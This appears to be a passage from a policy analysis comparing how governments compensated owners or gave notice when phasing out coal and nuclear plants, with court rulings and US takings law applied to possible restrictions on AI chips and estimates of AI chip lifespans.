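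The critics seem to have been right about Germany's decision at the time, because the parties signed the contract without a convincing estimate that lignite was worth €4.35 billion. But several critics wrongly expected the market to make lignite worthless. RWE would probably have earned more by keeping its old plants open through the crisis than it will receive for closing them. A fixed payment agreed years in advance will usually turn out too high or too low, and this one could easily have been far too high.

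Germany also replied that it had bought more than closures. The companies gave up their right to sue in German courts and before international tribunals. They also accepted that the government could bring closures in the 2030s forward by three years without paying more. Agreed dates let the mining regions plan, and the government thought a phase-out without consensus might have failed. Germany never put a figure on these benefits, so nobody can check whether the price was reasonable.

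The Commission approved RWE's payment in December 2023 and LEAG's in November 2025, but only part of LEAG's is fixed. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission approves up to €1.75 billion German measure to support LEAG*, an approved formula will determine the compensation for lost profits. A formula suits plants that may run for another decade, because nobody can know yet what they would have earned in the late 2030s.

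### Hard coal: auctions with a deadline

Germany treated its hard-coal plants differently. These plants can buy coal from anywhere in the world, so closing one doesn't leave a nearby mine without a customer, and many companies own them. The government could therefore make owners compete for compensation. In each auction, owners bid the amount they wanted for closing, and the lowest bids won, with an adjustment for how much CO2 each closure would save.

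The law reduced the maximum payment as the notice period grew, eventually to zero. It capped the bids at €165,000 per megawatt in the first auction and lowered the cap in steps to €89,000 for closures in 2026. From 2027 the government can order the remaining plants to close without payment. An owner who held out for a better price could keep earning from the plant in the meantime but risked getting no compensation.

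The first auction, in September 2020, closed about 4,800 megawatts for €317 million, an average of roughly €66,000 per megawatt. That was well under half the €165,000 cap and less than a quarter of what RWE got for lignite. The winning plants had to stop selling electricity from coal within weeks. They included Vattenfall's Moorburg plant in Hamburg, which had opened only in 2015 and cost about €3 billion. Vattenfall accepted no more than the cap because the plant was losing money.

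The auction rounds in 2022 and 2023 attracted too few bids because electricity prices had risen, and owners could earn more by staying open than they could request under the falling caps on compensation.

Germany paid several times as much per megawatt to close lignite plants as it did to close hard coal plants. This was partly because lignite owners had more bargaining power. RWE and LEAG together owned 90% of Germany's lignite capacity when the phase-out began, and Germany gave this as a reason why a competitive auction would have been difficult, so it had to negotiate. The lignite plants were also more profitable, and their owners had mines to wind down.

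### Alberta and Britain

The Canadian province of Alberta and the British government both announced in November 2015 that they would end coal power. Alberta set a deadline of 2030, five years after Britain's proposed deadline of 2025. Alberta also paid the owners of its coal plants, while Britain paid nothing.

The age of the plants explains most of this. Federal rules limited Canadian coal units to about fifty years of operation, so twelve of Alberta's eighteen would have had to close or cut their emissions by 2030 anyway. In November 2016 the province agreed to pay TransAlta, Capital Power and ATCO, which owned the other six, a total of about C$97 million a year until 2030, or C$1.36 billion overall. That is very roughly C$500,000 per megawatt of capacity.

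The newest of them had opened in 2011 and could have run until 2061. At a discount rate of 8% and with steady profits, fourteen years' notice would let the owner recover only about 69% of the value of a unit with forty-five years left. The formula would therefore predict a payment on top of a long notice period. However, Alberta based its payments on the plants' book value, not lost profits. The owners could also convert the units to natural gas, which reduced their actual loss. They did so faster than the agreement required, and Alberta burned its last coal for electricity in 2024.

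Most of Britain's coal plants dated from the 1960s and 1970s. Since 2013 their owners had paid a national carbon tax on top of the European carbon price, and by 2015 the tax had reached £18 per tonne of CO2. Coal supplied more than a fifth of Britain's electricity in 2015 and less than 2% in 2020, so nearly all of the decline came well before the deadline. The government later moved the deadline forward to October 2024, again without compensating the owners. The last plant, Ratcliffe-on-Soar, closed on 30 September 2024, when it was about 56 years old.

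Britain's coal closures are weak evidence that owners will accept notice instead of money, though they are often cited as proof. The plants had little value left to compensate, partly because the carbon tax had already destroyed much of it. A government would have faced much more resistance if it had given the same nine years' notice to new and profitable plants.

A high carbon price makes closure cheap only if it eliminates the plant's profit. European carbon allowances averaged €81 per tonne in 2022, above the €68.2 at which *Optimal Retirement of European Fossil Fuel Power Plants* has lignite owners closing their plants. Yet lignite was extremely profitable that year because electricity prices had risen much further.

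### Nuclear power

In Germany's first nuclear phase-out, the government and the utilities agreed in 2000 on a standard reactor life of 32 years, and parliament put this into law in 2002. Unusually, the law gave owners notice by converting each reactor's remaining years into an amount of electricity it could still produce, rather than by setting a closing date.

A reactor that started up at the beginning of 1985, for example, would have had 17 of its 32 years left on 1 January 2000, the date from which the law counted. If it normally produced 10 terawatt-hours a year, its allowance would be about 170 terawatt-hours. (The real calculation used each reactor's best years in the 1990s and added a small margin.) Running normally, it would use up its allowance at the end of 2016. If it stood idle for two years for repairs, it could run until the end of 2018.

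This protected owners from one of the risks of ordinary notice, that the plant breaks down during the notice period. Owners could also transfer allowances from older reactors to newer ones, and so close the least profitable plants first. The government paid nothing for the phase-out, but had to accept not knowing exactly when the last reactor would close.

In 2011, after the Fukushima accident, parliament added fixed closing dates. Eight reactors immediately lost their right to operate, and the other nine had to close in stages between 2015 and 2022. The allowances remained, but some owners no longer had time to use all of theirs. Companies had also invested in their reactors after a 2010 law, soon reversed, allowed them to run longer.

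In a March 2021 settlement, the government agreed to pay the four owners about €2.4 billion for the electricity they could no longer produce and for wasted investment, and the owners dropped their lawsuits. The rate for the lost electricity was between €28.7 and €33.2 per megawatt-hour. LEAG later complained to the Commission that this was much more per megawatt-hour than lignite owners would get. But unlike the lignite owners, the nuclear owners could base their claim on a specific amount of electricity set in the 2002 law.

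More than half of the money, about €1.4 billion, went to Vattenfall, which had been the main owner of two of the reactors that closed at once and had few others that could use the leftover allowances. RWE received €880 million, largely for an allowance from a reactor that had not run since 1988. The nine reactors that stayed open after 2011 all ran for at least 32 years, and their owners got little for them. The government paid mainly where it had cut into the time the earlier law had granted, much as the Dutch government did with its cap.

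Belgium gave more time and paid nothing. A law of January 2003 limited its seven reactors to forty years, so the first closures were twelve years away and the last twenty-two. If the youngest reactor could have run for sixty years at a steady profit, its owner would have earned about 86% of its remaining value during the notice period, at a discount rate of 8%. The owner had little reason to fight over the rest, particularly since a later government might change its mind. One did, and only some of the reactors closed on schedule.

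Sweden did the opposite at Barsebäck, which had two reactors of about 600 megawatts each. In February 1997 the governing party and two others agreed to close the first reactor by the middle of 1998 and the second by 2001. Both closed late, in 1999 and 2005, when they were 24 and 28 years old. The private owner, Sydkraft, received a stake in state-owned Vattenfall's Ringhals nuclear station, and the state compensated Vattenfall. The stake had an advantage over cash because it would gain value if electricity prices rose, just as the old reactor would have done.

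### How far notice replaced money

Cash compensation clearly fell as notice lengthened in cases where one government dealt with similar owners under one set of rules. Hemweg's owner received money because it got less notice than Amercentrale 9's owner, and the price caps for German hard coal fell to zero on a published schedule. Germany's revised calculation for RWE partly fits this pattern, since it counted lost profits only for units closing by 2025. But this was partly for convenience, because those units were enough to justify the whole sum and Germany did not need to forecast profits for the rest.

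The pattern mostly disappears across countries. Owners of new Dutch plants got ten years' notice and no cash, while owners in Alberta got fourteen years' notice and, for some units, more than half a million Canadian dollars per megawatt. LEAG will have had eighteen years' notice for its last plants and may still collect almost as much per megawatt as RWE. The length of notice is a poor guide to the payment unless one also knows how long the plant would otherwise have run and how much it was earning.

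Electricity prices affected the payments more than anything else. Vattenfall, Hemweg's owner, settled at 2019 prices, and RWE's Dutch subsidiary settled at December 2021 prices. If Hemweg had closed two years later under the same method, Vattenfall could have asked for several times as much. The choice of pricing date can therefore affect the payment more than years of notice do, and governments that fixed this date in advance were bound by it when prices changed.

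Bargaining power is harder to measure because the owners with the strongest position often also had the most valuable plants. Its clearest sign is that Germany paid for more than lost profit, including promises not to sue. An owner who can credibly threaten years of litigation can demand payment for dropping that threat, even if the plant is nearly worthless.

The table shows undiscounted cash amounts, with payments per megawatt rounded. Plant ages are at actual or planned closure unless the table gives another date. For the Dutch cap, "stopped" means the period when the limit applied.

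| Case | Announced or adopted | Stopped or due to stop | Age in years | Cash | Cash per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands: Hemweg | Dec 2019 | Dec 2019 | 25 | €52.5m | €81,000 |
| Netherlands: Amercentrale 9 | Dec 2019 | End of 2024 (coal only) | About 31 | None | None |
| Netherlands: three newest plants | Dec 2019 | End of 2029 (coal only) | About 14 | None for the ban | None |
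| Netherlands: 35% output cap | 2020 | Jan–June 2022 | 6–7 | €497.1m to two owners | About €190,000 |
| Netherlands: Onyx Rotterdam, agreed price | Nov 2021 | Still running in 2022 | 6 at agreement | Up to €212.5m | Up to €291,000 |
| Germany: RWE lignite | Jan 2019 | 2020–2030, one unit in reserve to 2033 | 18–60 | €2.6bn | €295,000 |
| Germany: LEAG lignite | Jan 2019 | 2028–2038 | 26–50 | Up to €1.75bn | Up to €263,000 |
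| Germany: hard coal, first auction | Jan 2019 | From Jan 2021 | 5 and over | €317m | €66,000 |
| Germany: hard coal, ordered closures | Jan 2019 | 2027–2038 | Varies | None | None |
| Alberta: six newest units | Nov 2015 | 2030 deadline, last coal 2024 | 19–44 in 2030 | C$1.36bn | About C$500,000 |
| Britain: all coal plants | Nov 2015 | Last plant Sept 2024 | 56 (last plant) | None | None |
| Germany: nuclear, 2002 law | June 2000 | When allowance ran out | About 32 | None | None |
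| Germany: nuclear, 2011 law | 2011 | 2011–2023 | 27–37 | €2.4bn | €28.7–33.2 per lost megawatt-hour |
| Belgium: nuclear, 2003 law | Jan 2003 | 2015–2025, later extended for some | 40 | None | None |
| Sweden: Barsebäck | Feb 1997 | 1999 and 2005 | 24 and 28 | Stake in another station, with state funding | Not comparable |

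## How much notice the law accepts in place of payment

The owners of the three newest Dutch coal plants got ten years' notice and no money. Two of them, RWE and Uniper, sued for €2.4 billion. Their lawsuit is the best test so far of whether a government may give time instead of cash, because the companies accepted that the Netherlands could outlaw coal power and argued only that it had to pay. The Dutch state (2022) replied in its June plea that the only question was whether society "must buy off polluters".

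### The companies' case

In 2003 the Dutch economics minister worried that the country relied too heavily on gas. He wrote to parliament that anyone thinking of building a coal plant had to be certain it could still run in fifteen years, and that the government had to provide stable rules. In 2004 the minister welcomed the idea of a new coal plant and said that, with emissions trading in place, he no longer objected to one on CO2 grounds. In 2008 the cabinet said it was open to investment in new coal plants.

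Uniper, then part of the German utility E.ON, made its final decision to build a coal plant on the Maasvlakte, in the port of Rotterdam, in April 2009, after consulting the government closely. It spent about €1.6 billion, and its environmental permit had no end date. According to Dutch News' *RWE and Uniper lose damages claim for coal plant closure* (2022), both RWE and Uniper said they had relied on being allowed to burn coal until the end of their plants' lives. The plants opened in 2015 and 2016, and parliament passed the coal ban in 2019.

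Uniper also argued that the ban would leave it with a worthless building. It could convert the plant to biomass but expected to lose money on it, and its lease allowed only a coal or biomass plant on the land. The companies could also cite the minister responsible for the ban, who had told parliament that unless the plants had some other way to operate, the ban would become a closure law and "in a sense expropriation".

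This is about as sympathetic as a coal company's case can be. The government wanted new plants, the companies built them, and the government changed its mind when the plants were almost new. But Uniper conceded that nobody had promised it could run the plant for its whole life without further regulation. Lazou's view is that an owner needs such a promise to claim lost future profits, so under that test the concession alone would defeat the claim.

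### The 2022 judgment

The companies relied on Article 1 of the First Protocol to the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects property, and on the equivalent article of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The Hague District Court rejected all their claims on 30 November 2022. The legal blog GAVC Law goes through the judges' reasoning paragraph by paragraph.

The judges first asked whether the companies had any property at stake. The state argued that uncertain future earnings don't count as property. The judges disagreed, because a long lease guaranteed the company the use of its site. They then found, in a paragraph each, that the ban interfered with this property, had a basis in law and served the public interest. They still had to decide whether the ban struck a "fair balance" between the public interest and the owner's rights, or placed an individual and excessive burden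 on the owner.

Whether notice can replace payment depends partly on how severely the state interferes with property. A state normally has to pay when it expropriates property but may not have to when it only regulates how owners use it, although the lack of payment still counts against it. A rule can amount to expropriation even if the owner keeps the title, but the Dutch test is strict. According to the Climate Litigation Database's *RWE and Uniper v. the Netherlands (Ministry of Climate and Energy)*, a company that has to end its business has not been expropriated if it keeps any economic interest in its assets or any meaningful way to use them. The judges classed the coal ban as regulation because RWE and Uniper would still have valuable sites with plants that could burn other fuels.

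They then considered what the companies could have foreseen. Ministers had often supported modern coal plants, but always on condition that the plants fit Dutch climate commitments. A company planning a plant in 2009 could not expect to run it without limits until 2040, especially if it failed to cut the plant's emissions drastically by 2020. Taking part in the European emissions trading system did not help the companies' case.

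Finally, the District Court thought the ten years before the ban took effect gave the owners enough compensation. During that time, they could keep earning from coal, limit their losses, look for other uses for the plants and invest in converting them. A converted plant might not make a profit, but the judges regarded such uncertainty as normal in energy markets.

### On appeal, the warning mattered more than the ten years

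Uniper lost again in June 2025 before the Hague Court of Appeal (Gerechtshof Den Haag, 2025), but the court's reasons give less support to a government that wants to rely on notice.

The appeal judges doubted that the plant would have to close in 2030. Uniper had told the public that its coal sites "have good locations and useful infrastructure", and it had planned a hydrogen plant on the Maasvlakte. It also held the land on a lease of more than 79 years. But the judges assumed the worst case for Uniper, in which no conversion would be profitable and the ban was a very serious interference with its property. They also rejected the state's argument that coal would be unprofitable by 2030 anyway, because coal prices and the price of future carbon allowances had fallen sharply since the state made its forecast.

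The judges gave the ten years' notice only "some weight" against this loss. Uniper could use its plant without restriction until 2030, and the government had chosen the latest date compatible with its climate obligations. But the judges thought the main issue was whether the state could ban coal without paying compensation about fifteen years after the plant opened. At a discount rate of 8%, a plant that runs for forty years at a steady profit earns a little over 70% of the present value of its lifetime profit in the first fifteen. The judges made no such calculation and did not ask what share of the loss the notice period covered.

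The warning Uniper had received before it invested weighed heavily against it. A 2005 government report stated that a coal plant built then would last until about 2050, by which time it would no longer be allowed to emit CO2. It added that within ten years of opening the plant, the owner might face a decision on capturing the CO2 and storing it underground. In 2007 a minister wrote that companies had to allow for this in their financial forecasts. Uniper's own letters also counted against it. In 2008 its predecessor told the city of Rotterdam that it expected full-scale capture at the new plant to be feasible in 2020, but the plant never captured any CO2.

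Uniper objected that no law or official statement before 2009 had mentioned a ban. The judges thought it was enough that a careful professional investor should have expected some such measure if carbon capture failed. They cited a European case about an Irish mussel company that bought a new boat even though it knew legal proceedings might interrupt its fishing.

That standard is demanding, because ministers had said they would require carbon capture, which is not quite the same as banning coal. But the requirement would also have forced plants to close if carbon capture was too expensive for them, so Uniper had reason to know that its plant might not run for forty years.

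RWE's Amer plant, which got five years' notice, was an easier case for the judges. Gerechtshof Den Haag (2025) noted that the plant had run since 1993, would reach the end of its technical life in 2033 and had already switched to biomass with €2.3 billion in state support. RWE had originally claimed €62 million, but the judges considered the interference moderate at most and awarded it nothing.

### The treaty claims

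RWE and Uniper had also taken the Netherlands to international arbitration in 2021 under the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investors in energy. The arbitrators might have judged the ten years' notice more harshly than the Dutch courts, but they never ruled on it. The Netherlands asked the German courts to declare the arbitration inadmissible, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice did so in July 2023, because EU law does not allow investors from one member state to take another to arbitration under the treaty.

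The Dutch climate minister pointed out in *Brief van de Minister voor Klimaat en Energie* (Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat, 2023) that the ruling did not bind the arbitrators. But RWE asked to withdraw its claim in October 2023, and the arbitrators closed the case in January 2024. Uniper had already dropped its case after the German government rescued its parent company and asked it to do so. SOMO, a Dutch group that campaigns against such arbitration, put the state's legal costs up to July 2023 at €5.4 million in *RWE’s arbitration case against Dutch state over coal ban inadmissible* (2023).

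The German ruling concerned only disputes within the EU. An investor from outside the EU could still bring a claim if its country has an investment treaty with the government ordering the closure, and it is unclear how many years of notice would defeat that claim.

### When a government takes back time it has given

The strict Dutch test for expropriation came from a dispute over mink farming. In 2012 parliament banned fur farming but gave existing mink farmers until 1 January 2024 to stop, so that they could earn back their investments. It also offered to help pay for demolishing their sheds. The farmers sued for compensation and won in 2014, but lost on appeal. The Supreme Court upheld the law in December 2016.

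In 2020, the coronavirus spread through the mink farms and from mink to people. The Dutch government brought the end of mink farming forward from 2024 to early 2021 and set aside more than €100 million to compensate the farmers. They had received no general compensation for losing their business after 2024, but the government paid them for the three years they lost before then. It also had to pay when it capped the output of coal plants that it had allowed to run freely until 2030.

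Germany's Federal Constitutional Court explained the difference in a ruling on nuclear power, also in December 2016. The judges held that the 2011 phase-out was not expropriation because the state had not acquired the reactors. The state could therefore set fixed closing dates, and impose most of the resulting losses on the owners, without compensation. But the judges specially protected the electricity allowances in the 2002 law, because the owners had received them in return for accepting the first phase-out.

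An owner that could still use up its electricity allowance in its own reactors before the new closing dates needed no remedy. RWE and Vattenfall could not, so the law had to offer them something for the electricity they would never produce. Owners were also entitled to a remedy for money they had spent in reliance on the 2010 extension of reactor lives before its reversal in March 2011. The extra years averaged about twelve per reactor and were worth far more than the wasted spending, but owners had no claim to them because the judges considered them a political gift that a later parliament could take back.

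Parliament could have remedied the loss with time instead of cash, by letting some reactors run longer or by ensuring that owners could sell their unused allowances on reasonable terms. It chose cash, which did not have to cover the full value of the loss, and the settlement followed in 2021.

A government that isn't sure how dangerous an asset will become should therefore be careful about the first closing date it announces. A long notice period costs the treasury nothing to grant, but the owner can demand money if the government later shortens it. The government can limit this risk by reserving the right to bring the date forward, as Germany did in its lignite contracts. For AI, the law could also name the events that would trigger an earlier date, such as a model showing a particular dangerous ability, so that owners know from the start how much of their notice period is conditional.

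### American zoning and the time to recover a cost

American cities have long faced a smaller version of the same problem. A street that a city zones for housing may already contain a workshop or a scrapyard. Cities usually let this "nonconforming use" continue, but some set a date by which it must end. They call this method amortisation, because the period is supposed to let owners recover their investment.

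*City of Los Angeles v. Gage* (1954) is the classic decision accepting notice in place of payment. Gage had run a plumbing supply business from a residential lot since 1930, and in 1946 the city gave such businesses five years to leave. A California appeal court upheld the deadline. Moving would cost Gage about $5,000, which was less than 1% of the lowest revenue he could expect in five years. The court reasoned that ending an existing use of land after a reasonable time differs only in degree from restricting future uses.

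Gage, though, could easily move and sell the same pipes to the same customers from another address, whereas the owner of a coal plant can't take the business somewhere else. Amortisation also sets a lower standard than full compensation, because it requires only that owners recover their costs, regardless of the profit they could still have made. The owner of an old plant with a book value of zero might get no notice, however much the plant still earns.

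Pennsylvania's highest court rejected notice as a substitute for payment in *PA Northwestern Distributors v. Zoning Hearing Board* (1991). An adult bookshop had opened in Moon Township in May 1985, and within weeks the township proposed restrictions that would give the shop 90 days to comply. The chief justice would have ruled only that 90 days was too short, but the majority held that no period would be long enough under the state constitution. It reasoned that the government must pay to end a lawful use that is neither a nuisance nor abandoned, because otherwise it could get rid of any use it disliked just by waiting.

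The majority had a point, since an owner always loses something unless the notice period lasts as long as the asset would have. But most regulation also causes owners some loss, and under the ruling a Pennsylvania town cannot pay less by giving generous notice. Many other states allow amortisation if the period is reasonable. Judges decide what is reasonable by comparing the owner's loss with the public benefit.

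Los Angeles later tried a much longer period. In December 2022 the city banned new oil wells and gave existing ones twenty years to close. In September 2024 a judge struck the ordinance down, but only because state law on how companies produce oil overrode the city's ban. The judge therefore did not decide whether twenty years was long enough. California then passed a law that expressly lets local governments restrict or prohibit oil production.

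### Possession and restriction under the Takings Clause

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government to take private property for public use "without just compensation". Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States might use this Takings Clause to consolidate AI chips by taking them and paying their owners. If the government only restricted the chips, whether it would have to pay depends on the distinction between physical and regulatory takings.

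When the government seizes or occupies property, or authorizes someone else to do so, this is a physical taking and it must pay, whatever its reasons. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court applied this rule to the share of their raisins that growers had to hand over under a price-support scheme. The court wrote that the government must pay "when it takes your car, just as when it takes your home", and the same reasoning would cover AI chips.

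In a regulatory taking, the owner keeps the property but a rule destroys much of its value. Courts usually weigh three factors from *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978): how much the owner loses, how far the rule upsets the owner's reasonable investment expectations, and what kind of action the government has taken. Owners usually lose, with an exception for rules that eliminate all economic use of land, under *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992). But the court also warned in *Lucas* that owners of movable goods should expect that new regulation might make those goods worthless.

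The closest American precedent for switching off chips may be a wartime order to close gold mines. In 1942 the government gave the mines about two months to stop operating, hoping that the miners would move to mines producing metals needed for the war. The owners sued for compensation, but in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining* (1958) the Supreme Court refused it because the government had never taken possession of the mines. The Court thus accepted about two months' notice without payment, though for a wartime order that ended with the war.

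### Applying the tests to chips

A chip buyer today has had less warning from governments than Uniper had in 2009. Dutch ministers had said for years, publicly and specifically about coal plants, that emissions would have to fall drastically during the plants' lives. No American official of ministerial rank has told buyers that their right to train large models depends on safety. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 promised faster permits for data centres, and Trump opposed global AI rules at the Shenzhen summit. A nonprofit's proposal is a poor substitute for an official warning, even if every chip buyer has read it.

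But the Dutch judges also used Uniper's own statements against it, and the heads of AI companies have warned about the dangers of AI. Scher and colleagues quote Sam Altman of OpenAI calling superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic estimating a 10–25% chance that something goes catastrophically wrong for civilisation. A company whose chief executive says such things can hardly claim to be surprised when a government restricts the technology. This argument is much weaker against a hospital or a university that bought a small cluster.

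Governments could easily supply the missing warning by announcing now that they may limit large-scale training if certain dangers appear, and repeating this whenever they grant a permit for a data centre. They could do this before deciding to close anything. Companies replace AI chips so often that within a few years most of the chips in use would have been bought after the warning, whereas a coal plant built before the warning might run for another thirty years.

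If courts instead asked, as in *Gage*, whether the owner has had time to recover the investment, the same deadline would affect owners differently depending on when they bought. A hypothetical cluster that cost $100 million and earns $50 million a year after running costs would recover its cost in two years, ignoring interest. An owner who bought it two years before the announcement would already have recovered the cost, but one who bought it the day before would get back only about $16 million during the 120 days in the draft agreement. The later buyer also had more warning, so a court would favour that buyer if it cared mainly about cost recovery, and the earlier buyer if it cared mainly about foreseeability.

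In most cases under the draft, the owner keeps some use of its property, which helps the government. An owner who can still sell inference from monitored chips has clearly kept meaningful use of them. An owner who relocates is in a similar position to Gage, since it can do the same work on the same chips at another address. Even if inspectors switch the chips off, Dutch judges would look at the business as a whole, and a company that owns its data centre still has a building with a large grid connection. A company that owns only chips in a rented hall would have a much better claim.

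A temporary shutdown is harder to judge. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the US Supreme Court held that a 32-month halt to building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking, partly because land regains its value when a ban ends. But a chip switched off for 32 months would permanently lose much of its earning life, so its owner could argue that a temporary order was permanent in practice. The government would cite the gold mines and what the court said in *Lucas* about movable goods. It would probably win if it could show a serious danger, since in *Miller v. Schoene* (1928) the Supreme Court let Virginia cut down diseased cedar trees, without paying for the trees' value, to save nearby apple orchards.

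In the United States, possession matters more than any of this. Under the draft, inspectors would at first need continuous physical access to the chips. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a rule letting union organisers onto farms for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year, was a physical taking. But it made an exception for inspections that the government may reasonably require in return for a licence. A government that made access for inspectors a condition of licensing large clusters would therefore be in a stronger legal position than one that simply sent inspectors in. Whether forced relocation would be a taking is less certain, because the owner would keep the title and the use of the chips but someone else would hold them.

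If the government takes the chips, it must pay for them even if it gave notice, but notice can reduce the payment. The owner is generally entitled to the market value on the day of the taking. If a chip would sell for $30,000 now and $20,000 in a year, a government that gave a year's notice would pay $20,000, and the owner would have had a year's earnings from the chip. Courts generally disregard any fall in price caused by the planned taking, so the government can't reduce what it owes by announcing a seizure and waiting for the market to collapse. The Constitution also allows the government to take the chips without waiting and settle the price later, as long as owners can sue for compensation afterwards.

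## Estimating how long AI chips stay valuable

Estimates of how long an AI chip stays valuable range from one year to more than nine. A year's notice would let the owner recover all of a chip's value if the lowest estimate is right, but only a small part if the highest is. The estimates differ partly because "the life of a chip" can mean how long it works, how long it takes to depreciate in the owner's accounts, how long leading developers train on it, or how long it makes a profit. Most of the evidence comes from four Nvidia designs: the V100 (2017), the A100 (2020), the H100 (2022) and the B200 (announced in 2024).

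### What people mean by a chip's life

AI chips rarely wear out. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) cites replacement records from Delta, an American research supercomputer. (A GPU is the type of processor that Nvidia sells as an AI chip.) Delta's operators replaced 0.36% of their A100s and 0.82% of their H100s a year. At the higher rate, about 95% of a cluster's chips would still work after six years. The H100 rate is based on only two failures in five months, and chips may fail more often as they age, but cloud companies' decisions also suggest that chips last. Microsoft's cloud business withdrew the V100 eight years after its launch, and Google's withdrew an earlier chip, the P100, after nine years, even though the chips still worked.

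People in this debate often cite a much higher failure rate of 9% a year. That figure comes from Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, when faulty chips and memory interrupted the work 220 times in 54 days. Zeoli points out that Meta was counting interruptions, not replacements, and that a restart fixes most memory errors.

Each company chooses the book life it uses in its accounts. *GPU Depreciation Explained* (Sean, 2026) lists the book lives for servers in the latest annual reports: five to six years at Amazon, five to 5.5 at Meta, generally six at Alphabet and two to six at Microsoft. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, uses six. None of these companies reports AI chips separately from other servers. The choice of book life affects reported profit but not cash. A company that spends $1 billion on servers records an expense of $333 million a year over three years, or $167 million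 a year over six.

On 1 January 2025, Amazon and Meta changed the accounting lives of their equipment in opposite directions. Amazon's *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements* say that the company shortened the life of some equipment from six years to five because technology was developing faster, particularly in AI. This added $1.4 billion to its expenses that year. Meta lengthened the life of most of its servers to 5.5 years, from four to five according to Hudson Labs, and its expenses fell by $2.9 billion.

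*Hyperscaler depreciation* (Cooper, 2026) explains why companies can estimate different useful lives for similar equipment without any of them being wrong. Under accounting rules, the estimate depends on how long the particular company expects to use the equipment, and companies have different plans. A firm that intends to sell its servers after three years should also subtract the expected resale price from the cost it spreads over those years. A company that overestimates how long it will use its equipment eventually has to record the cost it put off. Amazon, for example, took a charge of about $920 million on equipment it decided to retire early.

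Epoch AI measured how long chips stay at the training frontier, from a chip's release to the publication of the last model trained on it that ranked among the ten largest by training compute at the time. For the five designs since the V100 that had left the frontier, the median was 3.9 years, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5. Older designs had a median of 2.6 years. The 3.9-year median may be slightly too high, because developers publish models weeks or months after training them. But it may be too low, because Epoch AI excluded chips that had trained a frontier model in the previous seven months, and those chips could turn out to last longest.

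That study measures time from when the design goes on sale, not from when an owner buys the chip. So someone who bought a typical design two years after its release could have used it for frontier training for about two years.

Finally, analysts estimate a chip's economic life, the period in which it makes a profit, using rental prices, the share of chips that are rented, and the cost of power, space and staff. Compensation should be based on economic life because a chip's remaining value depends on its future profit. A chip that no leading developer wants for training may still earn money from inference for years, regardless of its value in the owner's accounts. The frontier measure matters mainly for an owner who loses only the right to train large models, because it indicates how long the chip would have earned more from training than from other work.

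### The case for one to three years

*Lifespan of AI Chips* argued in the autumn of 2025 that chips were useful for one to three years, about half as long as companies assumed. Its author, Kshirsagar, is a lawyer who directs the technology policy clinic at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP). He relied partly on an unnamed Google architect, who thought that heavily used chips would burn out within three years. The replacement records from Delta make the architect's estimate hard to believe.

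His other argument, that a chip can lose its customers while it still works, is better. Nvidia's newer GB200 runs inference four to five times as fast as the H100, so a company with old chips has to compete with rivals whose costs are far lower.

That November, Michael Burry, the investor made famous by *The Big Short*, also accused the big technology companies of understating their expenses by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028 by depreciating their chips over too many years. Nvidia replied that customers still buy old chips for inference and other less demanding work.

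Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans*, also by Kshirsagar, disputes this. Nvidia was selling more than $115 billion of data-centre equipment a year, and the market for used chips was a fraction of that size. A better generation also arrived every 12 to 18 months, before buyers could absorb the previous one. Falling rents seemed to confirm the problem. An H100 cost more than $8 an hour to rent at the peak but $2.10 by December 2025, when an A100 cost $1.35. Kshirsagar concluded that renters were paying little more than running costs.

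That probably understates what owners were earning. An H100 with its share of the server and cooling draws roughly 1.5 kilowatts, so at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour its electricity costs about 12 cents an hour. Space, staff and repairs cost more than that, but they would hardly use up most of the $2.10 hourly rent. The owner might never have earned back the purchase price at such rents, but keeping the chip running would still have made sense.

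Kshirsagar's strongest point is that when a data centre can't get more electricity, each old chip takes up power that a newer one could use. Suppose a kilowatt of old chips earns $2 an hour after running costs, while the same kilowatt of new chips would earn $5, or $3 after the cost of buying them. The owner should replace the old chips even though they are still profitable. Their economic life ends once the owner can actually buy a more profitable replacement.

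Fortune (2026) reported a similar estimate from Brightman, an investment analyst, who put the economic life of this hardware at about three years. He contrasted it with steel mills and rail tracks, whose owners could spread the cost over 40 to 45 years.

### What happened to rents in 2026

Rents for old chips then went up. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* reports that between March and September 2026 the price of renting an A100 at short notice rose 20%. The share of A100s with a paying customer went from 74% to 90%, even though providers were offering 13% more of them. In September, the Korean journalist 정 (2026) reported in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* that H100 rents had risen from $2.69 to $3.28 an hour in one month.

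CoreWeave signed a contract to rent out A100s into 2029, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*. CoreWeave's chief executive, Mike Intrator, told investors that older chips were renting "at or above" what they rented for years ago. He had said in late 2025 that when a contract for a batch of H100s ended, CoreWeave immediately rented them out again at 95% of the original rental price.

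Some of this evidence comes from companies with a financial interest in the answer. Ornn runs a market for computing power, and CoreWeave borrows and invests on the assumption that its chips will last. The 2029 contract is also weaker evidence than the headline suggests, because nine years is the age of the design, and CoreWeave may have bought its A100s well after 2020. But a chip with a life of one to three years would not have 90% occupancy and rising rents six years after its release. Brightman's estimate of three years also looks too short. Four years after the H100's release, renting one out at $2.74 an hour, a typical price in October, would bring in about $24,000 over a full year.

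Scarcity explains most of the reversal. Normally, the newest chips limit how much an older one can rent for. If a B200 does twice the work of an H100, nobody will pay more than half a B200's rent for the H100. When the newest chips sell out, their rents rise and raise that limit, and customers who can't get one at any price have to bid for older chips. In September an H100 rented for about half as much as a B200, at $3.28 against $6.75, so its rent could rise without making it poor value. The shortage had not eased by late November, when a B200 cost $9.52 an hour according to the measure in EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

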